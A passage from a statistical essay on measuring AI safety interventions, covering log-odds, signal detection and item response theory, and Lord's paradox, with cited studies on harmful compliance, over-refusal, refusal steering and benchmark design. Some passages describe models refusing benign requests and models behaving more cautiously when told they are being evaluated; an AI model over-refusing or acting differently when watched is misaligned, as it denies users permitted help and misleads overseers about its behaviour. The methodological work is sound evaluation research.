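where v is the sampling variance of its log odds ratio. Suppose t is 1. A model with 100 failures in one arm and 20 in the other has a v of about 0.06, so its own data get 94% of the weight. With two failures and one, v is about 1.5 and the weight is 40%. With no failures in either arm, the weight is practically zero.

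The estimated benefit for Claude Haiku 4.5 would therefore be a prediction from other models. It may help a developer choose a system prompt, but it is not evidence that the prompt works on this model. The prediction also depends on the assumed bell curve, which doesn't allow for a separate group of models that almost never fail. Researchers should report these estimates with their wide intervals and check whether the slope B changes when they exclude the zero-count models.

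Zeros can also shrink a sample without anyone noticing. Bonás and colleagues compared each model's harmful actions in Hindi and English with a rank-based test. With the ethical prompt, 14 models did worse in Hindi, 4 did better, and 12 tied, mostly at zero, so only 18 of the 30 models provided evidence about direction. With the neutral prompt, only 4 tied.

More informative data require tests that the safest models sometimes fail. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their test environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. They warn that this can create an apparent effect through regression to the mean. If researchers adjust a scenario in which the AI faces a threat until the AI misbehaves, and then remove the threat, they should expect less misbehaviour even if the threat never mattered. To limit the problem, the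 team tested their changes on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. Researchers who need harder prompts to test a safeguard can similarly choose prompts using some trials with the safeguard on and others with it off, and then measure both arms with new answers.

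## A prompt that lowers harmful and helpful compliance alike

The methods so far mostly compare one rate with and without an intervention. Safety interventions can also increase over-refusal, so the same change can look like a different benefit depending on which rate is measured. A study of social pressure on language models shows that even measuring both rates can mislead.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They also asked every question with a note that endorsed one answer, for instance by claiming that leading experts or nearly all respondents had chosen it. The notes gave no reasons. Helpful notes endorsed the answer the benchmark counts as correct, and misleading notes endorsed the other.

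Harmful compliance is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a misleading note. Beneficial compliance is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a helpful note. With the most strongly worded notes, the models averaged 40.2% beneficial compliance and 31.8% harmful compliance on factual questions. On moral questions the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% beneficial and 37.1% harmful.

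Kim and Flanigan then tried a system prompt that told the model to act as an autonomous evaluator and not to conform to outside consensus without evidence. On moral questions, the prompt cut harmful compliance from 37.1% to 16.3% and beneficial compliance from 36.8% to 17.2%. Models that showed a larger drop in one also showed a larger drop in the other (r = 0.961). Kim and Flanigan suggest that this trade-off reflects "a structural constraint on instruction-based mitigation" rather than a quirk of particular models.

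### How much the shared baseline explains

If a model rarely follows notes, a prompt can't reduce its compliance by much. GPT-4o started at 13.1% harmful and 15.3% beneficial compliance, so neither rate could fall by more than about 15 points. GPT-4o-mini started at 68.2% and 62.4%, so both rates could fall at least four times as far. Across the nine models, baseline harmful and beneficial compliance correlate at 0.99. If the prompt had removed the same share of compliance from every model, the two reductions would also have correlated at 0.99, even if only the baselines linked them.

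In the published rates for each model, the share of compliance that the prompt removed ranged from less than 20% on Qwen3-32B to more than 90% on Llama-3.2-1B. Even if the shares removed from harmful and beneficial compliance had been unrelated, the common baseline would have produced a correlation of about 0.55 between the reductions. The correlation in the published table is 0.98, and it remains 0.96 after adjusting for the baseline and 0.88 when the reductions are measured in log-odds. The baseline could have produced much of the correlation but not all of it, and models that followed the prompt closely did so for both kinds of note.

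The two compliance rates would move together for a simpler reason. On the moral questions, the models' initial answers matched the benchmark 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. A misleading note after a correct answer and a helpful note after a wrong answer both point to the option the model did not choose. If the benchmark's labels are unrelated to the model's answers, they sort these notes into misleading and helpful more or less at random. Harmful and beneficial compliance then both measure the model's tendency to switch when a note contradicts it. Anything that changes this tendency will change both rates equally, and the correlation of 0.96 mainly shows that the measurements are reliable.

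Kim and Flanigan checked whether ambiguous questions caused the result by keeping only those on which at least seven of the nine models initially agreed. About two thirds of the moral questions passed this filter, far more than if the models had guessed independently. But the models' answers to these questions matched the benchmark only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for the factual questions that passed. The models may share a preference for one answer position or moral views that differ from the benchmark's labels, or converting the questions to two options may have introduced errors. In each case, the labels would not reliably show which notes were helpful.

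On the factual questions, the same prompt raised the average ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance from 1.59 to 1.95, which is also evidence against a general constraint. Even this ratio is hard to interpret, because the two rates come from different questions. Models are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they may switch more often after helpful notes without recognizing that the notes are helpful.

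The relevant evidence on whether the trade-off is one-to-one is the average difference between the reductions in harmful and beneficial compliance, which was 1.2 points (95% confidence interval from about −2 to 4). A correlation across models cannot establish a one-to-one trade-off, because a prompt that cut harmful compliance by exactly twice as much as beneficial compliance on every model would also give a correlation of 1.

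A better test would use moral questions that have carefully checked labels and that the models answer clearly better than chance. Researchers could then fit a regression to the individual answers, with separate terms for each model and question, to test whether the prompt changes the log-odds of switching more for misleading notes than for helpful ones. They would also need to try several prompts, since the failure of one doesn't show that no instruction can work.

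Even without that test, the equal reductions show that this prompt did not make the models more selective on these questions. A study that measured only harmful compliance would have reported a 21-point safety gain and missed the equal drop in helpful compliance.

### Discrimination and the threshold for refusing

Signal detection theory treats the ability to distinguish two kinds of case as separate from the readiness to respond. Applied to refusals, it assumes that each request gives a model evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests tend to give more evidence than benign ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more benign ones.

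Let H be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and F the refusal rate on benign prompts. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average harmful request and the average benign one, measured in standard deviations. The refusal threshold, c, is 0 when it lies halfway between the two averages, positive when the model refuses less readily than that, and negative when it refuses more readily.

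Suppose two models have the same discrimination, and a safety prompt lowers both thresholds by 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 90% → 96% | 50% → 69% |
| Benign prompts refused | 10% → 22% | 0.5% → 2% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.56 → 2.56 | 2.56 → 2.56 |
| Threshold, c | 0 → −0.5 | 1.28 → 0.78 |
| Correct decisions, with equal numbers of both kinds | 90% → 87% | 75% → 84% |

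The prompt had the same effect on both models, and neither became better at recognizing harm. Yet it appears to reduce harmful compliance three times as much in Model B as in Model A, with almost no increase in Model B's over-refusal, and it appears to do more harm than good in Model A. Someone who looked only at harmful prompts would see the familiar pattern in which the less safe model improves most.

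Converting to log-odds removed much of the apparent interaction in the AgentBoundary scores, but it does not quite remove this one. The odds of refusing a harmful prompt rise by a factor of 2.9 on Model A and 2.2 on Model B. These factors differ because the theory assumes normal curves, while log-odds correspond to logistic curves, which have a slightly different shape.

The nudging results look similar in these terms. If following a helpful note counts as a correct response and following a misleading one as a false alarm, the average rates on moral questions give a d′ of about 0 both with and without the prompt. With the prompt, the threshold for following a note rises from 0.33 to 0.96. The models became much more reluctant to follow notes but no better at telling helpful ones from misleading ones.

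These formulas assume that the evidence has the same variance for harmful and benign requests. If it does not, changing the threshold alone changes the calculated d′. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 for harmful requests and 1 for benign ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 then lowers d′ by 0.17, even though the model separates the requests as well as before. Researchers can check the assumption by measuring the same model at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(F), which gives a line with a slope of 1 if the variances are equal.

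### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth used this framework to analyse their 13 models and eight families of system prompt. Every model had a lower threshold with prompts that emphasized refusing (0.30 on average) than with prompts that emphasized answering (0.55 on average). This difference is about half as large as the shift in the example. Discrimination varied much less between prompt families, with d′ ranging from 2.25 for prompts that told models to rely on evidence to 2.46 for prompts that emphasized answering.

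More detailed instructions also mainly moved the threshold. It fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with prompts that also gave a default for uncertain cases. Discrimination stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. If a developer makes a vague safety prompt more precise, the model may therefore refuse more harmful requests without getting better at identifying them.

Most of the variation in discrimination came from the models, but comparing its absolute level across models is risky. A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth added half a refusal to each refusal count and one request to each total. This correction limits how high d′ can go on a small test. A model that made no errors would get a d′ of 3.7 on 15 harmful and 15 benign requests, but 6.1 on 425 of each. The three proprietary models are hard to compare with the others because they were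 tested on so few requests.

The analysis also treats all non-refusals alike. If a prompt leads a model to answer a harmful request with a safe alternative instead of a refusal, the refusal rate and d′ both fall, even though the answer is still safe.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved the threshold directly. They studied whether models know when an action is warranted, using questions such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They then adjusted the models' internal activations to make them readier to act, and trained models to imitate their own adjusted versions. The training shifted the threshold without a significant change in discrimination. On six other benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act, as with Model B, and fell for models that had been too ready, as with Model A.

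The starting threshold did not predict every result. On a test of when to use tools, Mistral-24B went from reluctant to act to slightly too ready to act when Dong and colleagues adjusted its activations without retraining it. Its threshold ended closer to the midpoint, but its accuracy fell 3.2 points. The test offers four possible replies, so accuracy depends on more than whether the model acts.

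Dong and colleagues also found that a threshold can reflect the wording of a test. Four of the 16 models they examined more closely seemed reluctant to act largely because they were biased toward answering "No". Rephrasing the questions so that "No" meant acting revealed this bias. They warn that a threshold estimated from an ordinary benchmark depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so a c of 0.3 on one set of harmful and benign prompts may not mean the same as 0.3 on another.

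Interventions can still make a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. *OPIUM* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward refusing by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. Attack success fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with benign requests also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A second method, designed both to refuse harmful requests and to comply with benign ones, lowered attack success less, to 27.5%, but raised full benign compliance to 61.3%.

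If anything short of full compliance with a benign request counts as a refusal, the first method lowered the threshold by about 0.54 and raised d′ by 0.17. The second left the threshold almost unchanged and raised d′ by 0.27. With about 320 prompts of each kind, an increase of 0.27 is only about two standard errors. On Llama-3.1-8B, benign compliance was just 2 points higher with the second method than with the first. The evidence is modest, but it is enough to question the idea that any cut in harmful compliance must reduce helpfulness by as much.

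### Refusal rates and over-refusal across models

Differences between models likewise reflect both discrimination and thresholds. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). They conclude that a model's refusal rate essentially does not predict its vulnerability to harmful requests.

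Signal detection theory suggests instead that the correlation could be near zero because models differ in both their refusal thresholds and their ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. If only thresholds differed, models that refused more benign requests would comply with fewer harmful ones, making the correlation strongly negative. It would be positive if models differed only in their ability to tell the requests apart, because weak models would make more errors of both kinds. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the data are also consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction.

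Four models tested on the OR-Bench prompts show both kinds of difference. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with any safe answer to a harmful prompt counted as correct.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Harmful compliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
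| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B differ mostly in their refusal thresholds. Airavata-7B refuses far more benign prompts than Llama-3-8B and still complies with far more harmful ones, so no change in its threshold could make it as good. The exact rates depend on the judge, since Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges' labels agreed well on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance.

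Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found that a model's overall refusal rate was a bad guide to how well it distinguished dangerous biology requests from benign ones. They gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. The requests in each set differed only in whether the target was benign, borderline or potentially dangerous. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by Youden's J, which measures how much more often a model refuses requests with dangerous targets than those with benign ones.

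Youden's J is a better summary than the refusal rate, but it still depends on the threshold. Before the safety prompt, Model A in the example has a J of 0.80 and Model B has a J of 0.50, although their discrimination is the same. The prompt lowers Model A's J to 0.75 and raises Model B's to 0.67. Judged by J, the prompt helped Model B and harmed Model A. That may be the right conclusion for a company choosing a prompt, but it would be wrong to infer that Model B had learned to recognize harm better.

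The same property explains a result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). Steering a model toward refusing raised refusal rates on both harmful and benign prompts, and the gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths. If discrimination is constant, the gap is widest when the threshold lies midway between the two kinds of prompt, and it closes as the model approaches refusing everything. The wider gap is therefore not by itself evidence that moderate steering is especially selective.

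### Putting prompts and models on one scale

Signal detection theory, in this simple form, treats all harmful prompts as one group. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, gives every prompt its own difficulty. In its most common version, the probability that model m responds safely to prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)]).

The model's position on the underlying scale is θ. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the position at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The prompt's discrimination, a, is how sharply that probability rises near b. Unlike d′, which describes a model, a describes a prompt.

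If all prompts have a discrimination of 1.5, a model with a θ of 1 responds safely to 95.3% of easy prompts (difficulty −1) and 50% of hard ones (difficulty 1). An intervention that raises θ by 0.5 brings these rates to 97.7% and 67.9%. The gains are 2.4 and 17.9 points, but both reflect the same change in θ. If the formula fits, researchers can therefore use θ to compare models that answered different prompts, which they can't do with percentages or ordinary odds ratios.

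Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 prompts. They estimated each model's θ on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one dimension explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering benign requests. The two harmful sets lay at one end of refusal strictness and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. One of the statistical criteria favoured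 two dimensions over three, so the number is uncertain, but the data rule out a single general safety ability.

A high θ on HarmBench therefore partly means that a model is strict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every prompt, the median θ on HarmBench rose by 1.69. This large shift does not establish a large improvement in safety, because θ on harmful requests can rise either when a model recognizes harm better or when it refuses more readily. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing benign prompts as well.

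The strong trade-off on these benchmarks seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation that Al Hasan and Biswas found. This may be partly because several of their models had almost no harmful compliance, which left little variation from which to estimate a correlation. Weidener and colleagues note that the original OR-Bench study, which tested 32 models, also found that safer models over-refused more.

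### Why the scale knows little about the safest models

Like log-odds, the underlying scale has no upper limit, so it can seem to solve the problem of scores near 100%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues. Their θ estimates for these 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% could be almost five units apart. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method ranks the safest models more finely.

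The method's own formula for precision is less encouraging. Each prompt contributes information equal to

I = a² × P(1 − P),

and the standard error of θ is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total. A prompt that a model almost always handles safely contributes almost nothing. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. For a model that responds safely 95.7% of the time, the total information is about 41 and the standard error is 0.16. For a model at 99.9%, the total is about 1 and the standard error is 1.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval almost four units wide.

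A score of 99.9% on 1,000 prompts means one failure. A model with one failure and a model with two would get clearly different values of θ, but a second test could easily reverse their order. For a model that never fails, θ depends heavily on the prior, as the baseline did in the joint model. The prior also limits how far the estimate can rise after an intervention. A safeguard that removed most of a very safe model's remaining failures could therefore appear to have little effect.

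Item response models can at least help choose harder prompts for the safest models. In adaptive testing, the program picks each new prompt so that its difficulty is close to the model's current estimated level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such prompts reproduced the full ranking of models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of at least 0.92. But if none of the available prompts challenges the safest models, adaptive testing can't measure those models well either.

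### Prompts that work differently on different models

The scale also assumes that a prompt is equally difficult for all models with the same θ. Psychologists call violations of this assumption differential item functioning. For example, an exam question about sailing may be easier for students who grew up by the sea than for equally able students who did not.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in HarmBench results for 81 models. They grouped models into three bands by estimated θ and, within each band, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If θ captured everything that mattered, the developer would make no difference to how models did on any one prompt. The developer made a difference on 13 of 398 prompts, under a cutoff strict enough that chance would rarely flag even one.

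Most of the differences disappeared when Stewart and colleagues estimated θ separately for direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Only one prompt still differed between the developers. The copyright prompts correlated least with the others, probably because a model's success on them depends largely on which texts it has memorized. Two equally strict models could therefore get different HarmBench scores for reasons that have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

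The narrower comparison may also hide real differences. If one developer's models were better at all the copyright prompts, the separate copyright score would account for the advantage and no single prompt would stand out. Stewart and colleagues are right not to claim that the developers' models respond alike, because there are so few models and many are versions of one another.

An intervention can create the same problem by making models more likely to refuse some prompts while leaving others unchanged. Suppose a test has 20 prompts about weapons and 80 about other topics, and a safety prompt adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal on the weapons prompts only. Two models each start with a refusal rate of 82%.

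| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons prompts refused | 50% → 88% | 95% → 99% |
| Other prompts refused | 90% → 90% | 79% → 79% |
| All prompts refused | 82% → 90% | 82% → 83% |

Model C gains almost eight points and Model D less than one. Their baselines are equal, so neither noise nor headroom in the overall score explains the difference. The safety prompt has the same effect on every weapons prompt for both models, but Model C gains more because it had more failures of the kind the safety prompt fixes. The relevant baseline is therefore the score on the weapons prompts, and a single θ would wrongly suggest that the safety prompt works much better on Model C.

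Researchers can look for such selective effects by estimating each prompt's difficulty with and without the intervention and checking which difficulties change. Prompts whose difficulty stays the same can then serve as anchors that keep the two scales comparable. This requires many models or many answers per prompt, so with six models, comparing a few prompt categories chosen in advance is more realistic.

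Another check tests whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible for its θ. A model that fails easy prompts and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern even if its total score looks normal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be cautious only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, this check flagged at least 80% of the runs under every wording, with a false positive rate of 10%. θ itself changed by only 0.24 to 0.35, which would have been easy to overlook. When the instruction covered all prompts, the check flagged only about a fifth of the runs under two of the three wordings, because a model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model.

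Selective effects are one reason a result on one safety test may not hold on another with a similar name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks said to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. A model may rank as less safe on one refusal test and safer on another, so anyone claiming that less safe models benefit more needs to say which test they used to measure safety.

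## Lord's dining halls: comparing groups that start at different levels

Even when researchers agree on a test of safety, two standard ways of comparing groups of models can give different answers. One compares change scores. The other, called baseline adjustment or ANCOVA, compares final scores in a regression that includes the baseline. Psychologists use both methods. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* cites a review of leading psychology journals in which 77% of studies of change adjusted for the baseline and 23% did not.

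In 1967 Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, showed how badly the two can conflict. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints the puzzle. A university wants to know how the food in its dining halls affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. It weighs every student in September and again in June. Some students gain weight and others lose it, but within each sex the distribution of weights is the same in June as in September.

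The first statistician sees no average change in either group and finds no evidence that the food affected the sexes differently. The second fits a regression line for each sex that predicts June weight from September weight. The lines have the same slope, but the men's line is higher. Among men and women who weighed the same in September, the men weigh more on average in June, so the second statistician concludes that men gained more.

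Lord thought both conclusions were visibly correct, and doubted that any statistical procedure could properly allow for differences that existed before the study began.

Tu and Hodges (2025), in *Lord’s Paradox and two network meta-analysis models*, recreate the puzzle with 100 simulated men and 100 simulated women. The men start 14.7 kg heavier and lose 0.37 kg more than the women, a difference well within chance. With baseline adjustment, the men instead appear to gain 3 kg more. If b is the slope within each group, the two results are linked by

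adjusted difference = difference in change scores + (1 − b) × baseline gap.

The slope in the simulation is 0.77, so the adjusted difference is −0.37 + 0.23 × 14.7, or about 3 kg. The two methods agree only if the groups start at the same level or the slope is 1.

### The puzzle with refusal rates

Suppose the models in family A refuse 60% of harmful prompts on average and those in family B refuse 80%. An intervention leaves both averages unchanged. Within each family, a model that started 10 points above the average tends to finish 5 points above it, a slope of 0.5. The change scores show no difference between the families, but baseline adjustment gives family B an advantage of 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

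Among models that started at 70%, those in family A were above their family's average and finish at about 65%, while those in family B were below theirs and finish at about 75%, which accounts for the 10 points. This gap can appear even if the intervention does nothing. If the slope of 0.5 comes from noise, regression to the mean alone moves each model toward its own family's average.

In *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, Eriksson and Häggström (2014) simulated this situation with two groups of children whose abilities differed but never changed. Random errors in the test scores were enough to produce the paradox.

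Someone deciding which family to deploy may not need either analysis, because Family B's refusal rate on harmful prompts is 20 points higher after the intervention, whatever the reason. The same data therefore give a difference of 0, 10 or 20 points, depending on the question.

### What each answer assumes

Holland and Rubin (1982), in *On Lord's Paradox*, concluded that both statisticians described the data correctly, but that any claim about the food's effect depends on an assumption about what the students would have weighed in June on another diet. The first statistician's conclusion holds if each student's weight would have stayed the same. The second's holds if June weight would have been a linear function of September weight, with the same line for both sexes and the slope seen in the data. The study's data can't test either assumption, because all the students ate the university's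 food.

Pearl instead asks how the baseline came about. In Lord's story, sex affects September weight, which affects June weight, so September weight is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Pearl considers both statisticians right. The first estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain, while the second estimates the direct effect, which leaves out the part that runs through September weight.

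The answer changes in a version by Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown, in which two halls serve different food and heavier students tend to choose one of them. September weight is then a confounder because it influences both the choice of hall and the final weight. Pearl argues that only the second statistician is right here, provided that no unmeasured factor also influences both hall choice and final weight. Wainer and Brown thought that each statistician relied on an untestable assumption. In a later post, *Lord's Paradox* (2019), Pearl stressed that the answer depends on the assumed causes.

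Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021) are more critical of the first statistician in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*. They simulated the effect of waist size on later insulin levels, setting the true total effect at 0.200 and changing the role of baseline insulin in each simulation.

| Role of the baseline | Change score | Baseline adjustment | Final score alone |
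|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to waist size | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Confounder | 0.119 | 0.200 | 0.351 |
| Mediator | −0.031 | 0.050 | 0.200 |

When the baseline was a mediator, adjusting for it recovered the direct effect of 0.050, and the final score alone gave the total effect. The change score had the wrong sign for both effects. Pearl and Tennant and colleagues agree on the arithmetic, but Pearl treats the effect on the gain as a legitimate thing to estimate, while Tennant and colleagues think it rarely means anything useful unless the groups start out alike.

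A language model's baseline can be a confounder and a mediator at the same time. If a developer gives extra safety training to models that tested badly, the baseline influences the training, so it is a confounder. If the developer also filters harmful text out of the training data, this may raise both the baseline and the final score, which makes the baseline a mediator of the developer's overall approach. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of each is present.

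Comparing models with equal baselines can mislead for another reason, which Pearl illustrates with infant deaths. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. Smoking is still harmful, but when a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, the cause is more likely to be something more dangerous than smoking. Similarly, if a model refuses only 60% of harmful prompts despite careful data filtering, its problem may be harder to fix than that of a model with the same score trained on unfiltered data.

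In *The Chasm between Scientific and Statistical Inference Demonstrated by Lord's Paradox*, Shiffrin thinks the long debate has missed Lord's point that it is absurd to draw scientific conclusions from ANCOVA without a good reason to use it.

### Many students, two halls

The statistician Stephen Senn found a further problem with the two-hall version. *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox* (Senn, 2018) concludes that the first statistician is wrong, but the second is not clearly right. *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing* (Senn, 2019) explains that the adjustment uses the slope among students in the same hall, while the food varies only between halls. The adjustment is correct only if the average weights of different halls follow the same slope. This can't be checked with only two halls, because any difference between their averages could come from the food or from the baseline.

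The slopes within and between halls can differ widely. *The Many Halls Problem* (Senn, 2021) simulated ten halls and estimated a slope of 0.96 within halls and 0.42 between them. For two model families with a 20-point baseline gap and no average change, the within-hall slope would give an adjusted difference of 0.8 points, and the between-hall slope would give 11.6.

Model families have the same structure. A study of 40 models from two developers may contain plenty of information about individual models, but if each developer used its own training method, the error bars for the difference between methods must reflect how much developers vary. Two developers are too few to estimate that variation.

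### Random assignment

Lord's problem largely disappears if researchers assign the treatment at random. The groups then have the same baseline on average, so the term (1 − b) × baseline gap averages to zero and both methods are unbiased.

Adjusting for baseline scores is usually more precise than comparing change scores. If baseline and final scores have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the error variance relative to a comparison of final scores alone is 2(1 − ρ) for change scores and approximately 1 − ρ² for baseline adjustment.

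| Correlation between baseline and final score | Change scores | Baseline adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Change scores are worse than ignoring the baseline when the correlation between baseline and follow-up scores is below 0.5, because subtracting a weakly related number mostly adds noise. At high correlations, the choice between change scores and adjusting for the baseline hardly matters. *Simulation-based power calculations for planning a two-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* quotes advice that adjustment gains little above a correlation of about 0.8, which is common for stable conditions such as obesity.

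Randomized groups can still start at different levels by chance. If the slope is 0.5 and the treated group starts 4 points lower, its change score will overstate the benefit by about 2 points, because about half the gap would have closed anyway. Egbewale, Lewis and Sim (2014), in *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, examined such imbalances in 126 simulated trial scenarios and judged the other methods against the unbiased estimates from adjustment.

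### A noisy baseline

In a randomized trial, noise in the baseline makes adjustment less precise but does not bias it. When the groups really do start at different levels, noise creates a false difference. If no model truly changes, the slope within each family equals the reliability of the baseline, so adjustment reports a difference of

(1 − reliability) × baseline gap.

At a reliability of 0.5, the 20-point gap between families A and B produces the entire 10-point difference. With four times as many prompts, reliability rises to 0.8 and the false difference shrinks to 4 points. A regression cannot separate the stable part of a single baseline score from the random part, as Tennant and colleagues point out, so adjustment removes only part of the initial gap.

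Averaging several baseline measurements also helps. *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials* describes two trials of drugs for Huntington's disease that averaged scores from two pre-treatment visits. For the model families, averaging two baseline runs on separate prompts would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and cut the false difference from 10 points to 6.7.

More elaborate methods can lead to the same mistake. For example, the joint model for trials with different control risks moves noisy baselines toward a common average. Tu and Hodges give an example with six trials that compare treatment X with either Y or Z. Y and Z do equally well against X, but X has better results in the trials that include Z. The joint model lowers its estimates for X in those trials and raises them in the others, so Z appears better than Y. Researchers comparing model families should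 therefore let each family have its own average baseline.

### Prompts and filters

Researchers can run the same model with and without a safety prompt, so they can measure what it does without the prompt. Lord's study has no equivalent measurement because students can't spend the same year in two dining halls. If families A and B refuse as often with the prompt as without it, the prompt has no average effect on refusals in either family. The 10-point adjusted difference is not evidence that the prompt works better on family B.

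The same applies to filters and anything else researchers can switch on and off. Each model serves as its own control, so the difference between two families' average changes estimates how much the effects differ in percentage points, without adjusting for the baseline.

Explaining why the effects differ is harder. If the prompt helps family A more, the cause could be that family's lower baseline or any other difference between the families. Researchers could test the baseline explanation by training versions of one model to be slightly more or less strict, then trying the prompt on each. This would at least hold the model's size and original training data constant.

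### Training methods that developers chose

Training is different because developers choose methods for their own models. Suppose developer A reports that its method raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and developer B reports that a different method raised them from 80% to 90%. A's larger gain does not show that its method is better. The developers may have started from models of different sizes, filtered different data or measured the baseline at different stages of training. If both keep training until a model reaches an internal target, the model with the lower baseline will show the larger gain whichever method they use.

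Baseline adjustment does not solve this problem, because it estimates what would happen if the two models had started with equal scores, not with the same data, size and earlier training.

The best way to compare methods is to train copies of the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model), using a different method on each copy. The copies have the same history and therefore the same baseline, so researchers can compare their final scores directly. They should repeat the comparison with several checkpoints, preferably from different developers, because a method may work well on one and badly on another.

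Comparing methods also requires several training runs of each, with different random seeds. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points. Five runs of each method reduce this error to 1.9 points, but adding test prompts does not reduce it.

Outsiders usually cannot retrain a company's models, so they depend on what the company publishes. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in early 2025, called on companies to report results both before and after adding safeguards. At the time, OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities using "low-refusal" versions of Claude without defining the term, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards.

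FAR.AI had no access to models without safeguards, so it used a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge as a substitute. OpenAI's o1 scored 70–75% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, yet both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. The two seem about equally safe if we compare only compliance, but o1 could do more damage if its safeguards failed.

Publishing both scores would let outsiders calculate how much a company's safeguards changed a model's behaviour, if the company used the same prompts, judge and settings each time. It would not show which safeguard caused the change or whether another company's method would have done better. Companies could make the figures more useful by also publishing scores from intermediate stages of training.

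### When the slopes differ

Lord's second statistician could describe the group difference with a single number only because the two regression lines were parallel. If the slope were 0.5 in family A and 0.9 in family B, the adjusted difference could be 2 points for models that started at 60% and 10 points for those that started at 80%.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, ran into this problem. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that others had modified to refuse less and trained it in stages, first on conspiracy texts, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. They randomly assigned 835 people to read texts from one of the three resulting models, texts from GPT-4, or neutral statements. Each person rated their agreement with ten political claims before and after reading.

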